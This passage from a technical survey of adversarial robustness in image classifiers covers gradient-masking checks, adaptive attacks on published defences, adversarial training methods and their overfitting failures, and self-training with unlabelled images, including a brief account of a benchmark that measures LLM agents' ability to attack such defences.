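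| Change to the attack, each added to the last | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as published | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the decision boundary towards the original. But most of the drop in accuracy under attack came from changing two PGD settings. Carlini and colleagues see little point in limiting the number of steps, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

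A related check compares different one-step attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that reasonable versions of these attacks should give similar results, and that a large difference suggests the gradient's direction is not useful. The paper found signs of gradient masking in two published models, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. RobustBench lists both at about 90% clean accuracy and under 37% robust accuracy.

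**3. A white-box attack should succeed at least as often as attacks that do not use the model's gradients.** Such attacks include random sampling, black-box queries and transfer attacks, which use examples made for a substitute model. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if the white-box attack succeeds less often, the gradients are probably masked. In the thermometer encoding paper, for example, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on transferred examples. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing results image by image, because an average can hide a group of images on which only the black-box attack works.

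The opposite result is weaker evidence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. Existing black-box attacks also do badly against random defences, so a tester learns very little when they fail there.

A transfer attack exposed a weakness in Stable Neural ODE, the RobustBench entry whose score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. This model adds a block to an existing adversarially trained network, and the block computes its output by following a differential equation towards a stable point. The block seemed to add almost five points, because the original network scores 66.56% by itself, but examples transferred from that network removed any measurable benefit. AutoAttack alone would have missed this, even though it includes a black-box attack.

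**4. The attack has to target the defence as well as the classifier.** If a defence cleans the image first, the attacker has to compute gradients through the cleaning step or an approximation of it. One paper proposed compressing images to their strongest frequencies, and claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. This was implausible because changing 25 pixels is enough to alter the digit that people see. The paper's evaluation only used adversarial examples that were made for the plain classifier and then compressed. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together, and the median attack changed 14.8 pixels, about the same as for a model with no defence.

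The same mistake is harder to spot when the defence sits inside the network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operator before each activation function in a network that has already been through adversarial training. In each channel, the operator replaces any signal within a set number of standard deviations of the channel's training-set mean with that mean. The paper argues that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but can be exploited by an attacker.

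Inside that band, however, the output is constant and the gradient is zero, so ordinary gradient attacks receive no signal from the replaced values. BPDA supplies an approximate one. The RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show the effect on two networks:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
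| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Apparent gains of 1.6 and 1.0 points become losses of 0.6 and 2.1 points. No measured benefit remains, but all these figures are upper bounds, so the smaller loss does not establish that the operator does harm. Amini and colleagues set the width of the band by searching for the value with the highest robust accuracy, which may have contributed. If masking weakens the attack used in such a search, the search will favour settings that mask more.

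Some sources still cite a record of 75.3% for CIFAR-10, which is the AutoAttack figure without this correction. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence was reported at 99% and a later attack reduced that to 80%, other papers should quote 80%, because the original result is wrong.

*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports adversarially trained models that pass these checks. Black-box attacks on them were weaker than white-box attacks, AutoAttack left about the same accuracy as a strong gradient attack, and the loss changed smoothly around each image. The paper's larger CIFAR-10 model has 57.81% robust accuracy on RobustBench, and no other attack listed there has lowered that figure.

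Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on it.

### Thirteen defences tested with adaptive attacks

By 2020, the designers of nearly every new defence tested it with their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined whether those attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and read the papers and code for likely weaknesses before building their own attacks. These attacks reduced the robustness of all thirteen defences below the claimed level. They contacted every team, and twelve confirmed that the results were accurate.

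Six of the results on CIFAR-10 are below, at ε = 8/255 except where stated.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After the new attack | What the new attack added |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients averaged over nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Stable arithmetic and a new loss |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | More and larger steps |
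| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Gradients through the random mixing of images |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | EOT over 40 random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | A loss that tracks success |

Every tool in the last column was already well known. The designers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without asking what would break theirs. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, is typical. Its designers used BPDA for the reconstruction and restarted the attack several times, but computed each step with a single random mask. Averaging over masks also lowered the accuracy under attack of the version without adversarial training from 35% to 15%.

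The mistake in the last row of the table is subtler. The defence trains one detector per class and predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every class's score equally also increases this value without changing the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class and increased its score relative to the others, then repeated this for every wrong class. They call a loss "consistent" if raising it always makes the attack stronger. An attack with an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser, so adding more steps won't reveal the problem.

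Detectors of adversarial examples failed for another reason. They recognised traits of particular attacks, which is much easier than recognising adversarial examples in general. One detector added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the class scores shifted in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD produces examples with abnormally high confidence, while minimum-change attacks stop so close to the boundary that noise easily changes the answer. The detector could recognise both traits. Tramèr and colleagues then used PGD to make examples whose scores matched those of a clean image from another class. The simplest version of the detector caught 17% of these examples, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

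These results also support the warning from thermometer encoding. ME-Net with adversarial training scored 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone scores over 40%. Asymmetrical adversarial training and k-Winners-Take-All also scored below ordinary adversarial training. Anyone who adds a component to adversarial training should therefore also report the result without it, using the strongest attack on each version. A high score for the combination may come entirely from adversarial training, or from an attack that the new component has weakened.

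Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen papers to be instructive, so the failure of all thirteen defences doesn't show how often defences fail in general. But the wider record is also poor, and *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

A tester also has to decide when to stop, because no number of failed attacks proves robustness. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% for asymmetrical adversarial training because doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 random starts had gained only one more point. Neither the defence nor the attack was complicated enough to hide an obvious error. Stopping there was still a judgement, and a better attack could overturn it.

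### Automating the attack

Adaptive attacks take skilled work, so automating them would help. Tramèr and colleagues thought this impossible in general, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack had covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks broke completely.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language-model agents can attack defences in place of human researchers. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, selected from an initial 612,495 by a process that kept only defences that could be run. It also includes 24 defences that had been rewritten as exercises for a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial examples within a standard perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy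 falls below half of its clean accuracy.

In the version published at the ICML conference in July 2025, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the defences in real research code. The best single model named there, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30% respectively. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. These results replace those in the first preprint, from March 2025, where no agent broke more than 21% of the real defences.

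The preprint is still useful for its account of where agents got stuck. Its best agent on real code, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, worked in four stages:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

Many attempts failed before any attack began because the code was awkward or outdated. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an older software library. In the later stages, the obstacle was gradient masking. The agent never found a way to repair a defence's gradient when it gave no useful direction for an attack.

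Even a perfect agent would not break all of the real defences, because some are forms of adversarial training, and a sound one may keep more than half its clean accuracy under any attack. The 37% figure is from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so current agents can probably break more. If an agent breaks a defence, the defence is not robust, but a failure to break it is only weak evidence of robustness. In the preprint, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so it is worth trying an agent before a researcher spends days on an attack by hand.

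## Adversarial training with labels

Adversarial training on PGD examples has kept most of its published accuracy under adaptive attack, unlike most of the defences meant to replace it. But it is slow, and a run that seems to be going well can end with a model that is much less robust than it was earlier, or not robust at all.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that keep it low after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

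min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x with labels y, and δ is the change to an image. The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization is training. If training could bring the expression close to zero, no permitted change to those images would fool the model, regardless of the attack used.

For a linear score, the inner problem has an exact answer, which shows what the objective rewards. Let y be +1 or −1, so that the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. The worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

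worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε Σ|wᵢ|

In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, the last term is 0.96, so a dog photograph with a score of 0.5 starts training with a margin of −0.46. Training can improve the margin by raising the clean score or by shrinking weights. Each unit of weight subtracts ε from the margin, so it helps only if it raises the clean margin by more than ε on average. Ordinary training also uses clues weaker than that, because thousands of them together improve clean accuracy.

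A deep network has no such formula, so training runs PGD to find a damaging δ and then computes the gradient for the weights at x + δ. Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, so it isn't obvious that this gradient is valid. Danskin's theorem shows that the change in δ can be ignored if the loss is smooth and δ is an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum and the loss of a piecewise linear network has kinks. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

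They also found that robust training needs a larger network than standard training does. Some small MNIST networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

### The training loop

Training goes through the images in batches, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. For each batch of images x with labels y, the program does the following:

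1. Run K steps of PGD from a random start to find a δ that raises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y).
2. Run the final x + δ through the model, compute L(θ, x + δ, y) again and backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to the weights θ.
3. Update the weights to lower this loss, discard δ and take the next batch.

The true label determines which class the attack moves away from in step 1 and which answer the model learns to give in step 2. The weights don't change until step 3. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start in the next epoch anyway.

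Most papers on CIFAR-10 use settings close to these:

| Setting | Usual value |
|---|---|
| Budget | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
| Attack during training | PGD with 7 or 10 steps of 2/255 |
| Batch | 128 images |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 |
| Learning rate (size of the weight updates) | 0.1, divided by 10 at two points |
| Length | 100 or 200 epochs |

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained for 200 epochs and lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Gonçalves and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and lowered it at epochs 75 and 90.

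### Counting the cost

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With a K-step attack, each batch therefore needs K + 1 forward-backward passes instead of one. CIFAR-10 has 391 training batches at a batch size of 128, so 200 epochs take about 78,000 forward-backward passes in ordinary training and 860,000 with a 10-step attack.

Measured times closely match the number of passes each method needs. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports times for three methods with the same network on one graphics card. An epoch took 105 seconds with 7-step PGD, which should need eight passes, and 25 seconds with FGSM, which should need two. It took 13 seconds with "free" adversarial training, which needs only one because it gets the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass. The ratios of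 these times are 8.0 to 1.9 to 1.

However, the free method repeats each batch several times and needed many more epochs. It took 17.4 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with 17.5 for PGD and 6.3 for FGSM. All three used lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which greatly shorten training. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 83 hours on the same hardware, although it trained a larger network. Wong and colleagues' fast version of PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy.

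### TRADES

Standard adversarial training has no setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness at a fixed ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right without an attack but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The main CIFAR-10 model in "Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. Its robust error of 43.4% was therefore 15.1% natural error plus 28.3% boundary error.

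Training cannot minimise these shares directly, because a count of errors has no useful gradient. The derivation replaces the boundary error with something smooth. Take two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign is the answer:

1. If the clean answer is right, the attacked answer is wrong exactly when the two scores have opposite signs, so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. This condition doesn't mention the label.
2. Count every image for which some permitted x′ meets this condition, including images whose clean answer is wrong. The count can only get larger, so it is an upper bound on the boundary error.
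3. Replace each count of 1 with a smooth loss of f(x)·f(x′)/λ that is at least 1 whenever the signs differ. The result is still an upper bound, and it has a gradient.

The natural error gets an ordinary classification loss. With many classes, the usual form of the objective is

min_θ E[ CE(p(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) ]

where p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, CE is cross-entropy and β is 1/λ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two lists are equal and grows as they move apart. Zhang and colleagues' formula has a cross-entropy in the second term as well, while their released code uses KL. The attack is the same in both cases, because the two differ only by the entropy of p(x), which stays fixed while the attacker changes x′. The weight updates differ slightly.

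Suppose the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack, with the rest going to one other class. The first term is 0.105 and the KL divergence is 0.226. With β = 6, the loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or about 1.46. If the label were the other class, the first term would rise to 2.303 and the KL divergence would not change.

The outer loss therefore needs the true label, but the attack does not, because it pushes the prediction away from the model's own prediction on the clean image. At the clean image, the divergence between the two predictions is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the attack starts from a tiny random change. An epoch takes slightly more computation than in standard adversarial training, because the weight update uses both the clean and the attacked images. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second term could also be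 computed on unlabelled images.

They varied β on a ResNet-18, testing with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy gets worse as the value increases. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.

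The 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues and the 2019 TRADES model became the standard baselines for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein tested both with AutoAttack and found robust accuracy of 44.04% for the 2017 model, which has 87.14% clean accuracy, and 53.08% for TRADES. Both are now of historical interest, since the best entry on RobustBench exceeds 73%. The nine-point gap overstates TRADES's advantage because the two training runs stopped at different stages.

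### MART and adversarial weight perturbation

MART gives more weight to images that the model misclassifies before any attack. It makes its adversarial examples with the true labels, as standard adversarial training does, and trains the model to classify them correctly. It also adds a KL term like the one in TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives to the true class of the clean image. If that probability is 0.95, the term is multiplied by 0.05, so the image contributes very little to it.

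MART's advantage over standard adversarial training depends on the attack used to test it. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained several methods on a ResNet-18 and averaged three runs of each. MART's accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of standard adversarial training under 10-step PGD, but both scored 46.7% under AutoAttack. MART's clean accuracy was five points lower.

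Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the model's weights as well as the images. After making the adversarial examples, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, with a limit proportional to the size of each layer's weights. It computes the training gradient at that point, then returns to the original weights and applies the update there. This adds about one pass per batch. AWP favours weights for which the loss stays low when they change slightly, and such weights tend to work better on new images. It can be added to standard adversarial training or to TRADES.

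In figures that Wang and colleagues collected for a similar network, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) had 50.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.1% clean accuracy. Averaging the weights from many points in one training run gave 49.9% robust accuracy and 83.5% clean accuracy. The results come from different papers, but they suggest a much simpler method does about as well.

### Catastrophic overfitting

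Training with a one-step attack would take two passes per batch instead of eight or eleven. Researchers had long dismissed this approach because models trained on FGSM examples weren't robust to PGD. Wong and colleagues found that whether it works depends on the step's starting point and length. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts. The third column, calculated for this report, is the typical size of the change to each number, assuming that the gradient's signs don't depend on the random start.

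| Start | Step α | Typical change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 100% of ε | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 82% of ε | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 89% of ε | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% of ε | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The failed runs look normal at first. Within a couple of epochs, accuracy under PGD falls to zero, even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. A training log that records only accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, therefore shows an improvement just as the model loses its robustness. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

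Training only on the corners of the permitted region does not by itself cause the collapse seen in FGSM training. FGSM from the clean image moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so the model sees only these corners. The suspicion was that the model could therefore remain wrong in between, and that a random start would help by filling in the gaps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this by training on PGD examples pushed out to the corners. The model had 50.6% robust accuracy, the same as with ordinary PGD training.

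The paper's explanation is that a random start makes the final change shorter on average, and the gradient at one point is a better guide over a shorter distance. The table fits this explanation. A step of 16/255 is twice the budget, so clipping sets every number in the change to the limit wherever it started, and the random start does not affect the size of the change.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) stresses recovery from collapse instead. Its training method left out the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The model lost its robustness several times but regained it each time. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns how often the single step goes wrong and the other concerns what happens afterwards.

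A random start often only postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Rice and colleagues found that the recommended step of 10/255 eventually failed in a 200-epoch run, and reduced it to 7/255. Larger perturbation budgets are also harder. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.2% robust accuracy with a random start and 30.7% with 10-step PGD training.

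The simplest safeguard is to run 5-step PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stop training if accuracy against it suddenly drops. With this check, Wong and colleagues' first failed run reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy because training ended so early. Another remedy is to penalise differences in the direction of the input gradient between nearby points, which keeps the one-step attack accurate.

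Wong and colleagues say that one-step training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. The evidence for this is good on MNIST, where exact verification of small networks at ε = 0.1 certified 96.8% of images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the claim depends on comparing one-step training with the 45.8% robust accuracy published by Mądry and colleagues. When both methods used the same network and speed-ups, 7-step PGD training reached 50.7% and the best one-step version reached 46.1%.

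### Robust overfitting

PGD training fails more slowly. Rice and colleagues showed that training for longer nearly always harms accuracy on new images in adversarial training, though it rarely does in ordinary deep learning. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then declined to 48.6% by epoch 200, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

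They found the same pattern on other datasets, including SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. All figures are robust accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

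The ImageNet row comes from continuing to train a published model, and its final figure varied by about nine points from epoch to epoch.

The remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, tested the network on attacked versions of them during training and kept the weights that did best. This gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, 0.2 points less than choosing the weights using the test set itself. When training ran to the end, penalising large weights, masking parts of the images and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent robust accuracy from falling as training continued. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but still lost some of it. Extra unlabelled images, combined with early stopping, were the only addition that clearly helped.

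The two kinds of overfitting leave different traces in the training curves:

| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | One-step training | One-step and PGD training |
| Speed | A couple of epochs | Many epochs, usually after the learning rate drops |
| Training images under PGD | Accuracy falls to zero | Accuracy keeps rising |
| Test images under PGD | Accuracy falls to zero | Accuracy peaks, then declines |
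| Clean test accuracy | Stays high | Usually changes little |
| Check that reveals it | PGD on a training batch | PGD on held-out images |

Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the problem in either case. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, it rose by half a percentage point while robust accuracy fell by eight points.

Early stopping also explains much of the apparent progress after 2017. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues' published code stops training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, which uses the best weights from each run, TRADES beats standard adversarial training by only 0.9 points under AutoAttack on each of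 two networks, and its clean accuracy is two to three points lower.

### What papers from 2025 and 2026 changed

Training on softer labels can limit robust overfitting. In adversarial distillation, a robust teacher model assigns a probability to each class, and a student model learns to match these probabilities on adversarial examples. A more robust teacher sometimes makes the student worse, although it would be expected to help more. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly.

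Researchers trained 60 models of each network design, using six methods and ten random seeds, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, with each model tested at its most robust epoch. The number of such images, out of 50,000, was 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn most of these images, so the images are not simply mislabelled.

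A short calculation shows why the teacher matters. With two classes, let s and t be the student's and teacher's scores for the right class, and let σ turn a score into a probability. The gradient of the student's loss with respect to s is

σ(s) − σ(t)

If the student cannot detect the feature that identifies the image, its score s stays near zero and σ(s) near 0.5. A confident teacher has σ(t) close to 1, so the gradient stays near −0.5 and keeps pushing the student to raise s, which it can do only by memorising noise in that image. If the teacher is also unsure, σ(t) is 0.5 and the gradient is near zero. An ordinary label acts like a completely confident teacher, which may be why standard adversarial training overfits.

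Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network that is unable by design to use one of the features. Real networks don't divide so clearly into features they can and cannot use, but the experiments are consistent with the proof. A teacher taken from its most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while the same teacher taken from its last epoch increased it. They recommend choosing a teacher that is uncertain about the images the student cannot learn, rather than the most robust one.

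Wang and colleagues instead weaken the training attack on some images. They call an image a boundary sample if the model classifies it correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget fools it. Varying the strength of the training attack on these images had almost no effect on robust accuracy but did affect clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the model much less robust. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a reduced, fixed budget for boundary samples.

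RAAT also adds a consistency term. For each image, RAAT makes two randomly altered versions, such as different crops, then attacks both and blends the results. The term trains the model so that its prediction for the blend matches its predictions for the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. Attacking two versions of every image roughly doubles the computation in a training step.

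The table gives Wang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Cons-AT, an earlier method, also uses two versions of each image, but requires only that the model's predictions for the two attacked versions agree.

| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
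| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% | 82.8% | 50.9% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% | 86.9% | 50.8% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% | 87.5% | 51.8% |

RAAT improves on standard adversarial training by about one point without losing clean accuracy, unlike TRADES and MART. On the ResNet-18, though, its lead over Cons-AT is 0.2 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues got a clearer gain by adding their method to ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages weights during training. On a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.7% to 51.7% and clean accuracy from 82.1% to 82.8%. RPAT, published in 2025, scores almost the same as ReBAT alone, at 50.8% and 82.3%.

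Gains of this size are smaller than the differences between laboratories. The A3 module of Gonçalves and colleagues reaches 47.3% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, three points above their own baseline but only 0.6 points above Wang and colleagues' plain baseline for the same network. Their baseline has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than Wang and colleagues', as would be expected of a model trained past its best epoch. An improvement is convincing only if the baseline in the same paper is trained as carefully as the new method, including early stopping.

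Other work tries to reduce the computation needed for the inner problem. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids the search for δ. In a piecewise linear network, each internal unit is on or off for a given image, and switching one changes the network's response along a single direction in the input. Johnson and Rim calculate a few sensitive directions from the signals of an ordinary forward pass, and training penalises the network for responding strongly along them.

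On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial changes cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The penalty takes as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 40-step PGD training for changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.2% of the image's, and 3-step PGD training up to 2%, but did worse for larger changes. Johnson and Rim tested it only on MNIST, and the directions describe the network accurately only close to the clean image, so the method is unproven at the perturbation sizes where PGD training is hardest to replace, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

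## Adding unlabelled and generated images to adversarial training

In Rice and colleagues' experiments on robust overfitting, extra unlabelled images were the only addition to early stopping that clearly helped. Nearly all leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench now train on images from outside the original 50,000. Some are photographs that nobody labelled by hand, and the rest come from image generators.

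### Why robustness takes more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues compared how many training examples a classifier needs for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy, using artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d numbers. In the simplest case, each number equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The learner isn't given this pattern, so it has to estimate a weight for each number.

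With d = 10,000, σ = 10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, a single number has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But the noise in the average of all 10,000 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a classifier that weights them equally is almost never wrong. An attacker can lower the average of a positive example from 1 to 0.75, which is still 7.5 standard deviations above zero. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the difficulty is learning it.

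A natural rule sets each weight wᵢ to the average of y·xᵢ over the labelled examples and scores a new example by the average of wᵢxᵢ. With one labelled example, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 10, so the average absolute weight is about 8. The attack lowers the margin by ε times the average absolute weight, which is a reduction of 2 here, while the average margin is only 1.

If we then add 100 unlabelled examples, the one-example classifier labels about 84 of them correctly. The 16 wrong labels cancel 16 of the right ones, which cuts the signal in each weight from 1 to 0.68. But averaging over 100 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 10 to 1.

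| Weights learned from | Average margin | Standard deviation | Loss of margin under attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 labelled example | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 labelled examples | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 pseudo-labelled examples | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.24 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

This rule needs one label to reach 84% clean accuracy and ten labels to reach about the same robust accuracy. Pseudo-labels remove the need for the other nine labels. Errors in the pseudo-labels do little harm because they shrink the signal in every weight by the same proportion, and multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions.

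Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap grows with the number of inputs. If σ is a small enough multiple of the fourth root of d, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. At a fixed ε, 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d, and no learning algorithm of any kind can do much better. (With 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.25, the proven minimum is below one example, so a cleverer rule might still beat the one in the table.)

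*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* proves that the extra examples don't need labels. Self-training on pseudo-labels reaches high robust accuracy with only as many labels as decent clean accuracy requires. The number of unlabelled examples needed grows at the same rate as the number of labelled examples that would otherwise be needed. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, the total needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so four times as many are needed when half are irrelevant.

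This doesn't prove that photographs behave the same way. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every number is +1 or −1, and found that a classifier that first rounds its inputs needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. They suggest that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is so much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is experimental. Their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on the test images.

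### Robust self-training

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* turns the argument into a training method for deep networks:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, with no attack.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new model on both sets with a robust loss, treating the pseudo-labels as true labels.

The classifier in step 1 only has to be accurate on clean images, so it can be trained by whatever method makes it most accurate on them. For CIFAR-10 it was a WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, which reached 96.0% clean accuracy. Step 3 used TRADES with a 10-step attack. Half of each batch came from the 50,000 labelled images and half from 500,000 unlabelled ones, so each unlabelled image had a tenth of the weight of a labelled one.

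The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection from which CIFAR-10's creators had picked and labelled their images. Most of the collection shows nothing from the ten classes. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these", removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images and kept the 50,000 images in each class that the classifier labelled most confidently, although many of those labelled as frogs or deer still showed something else.

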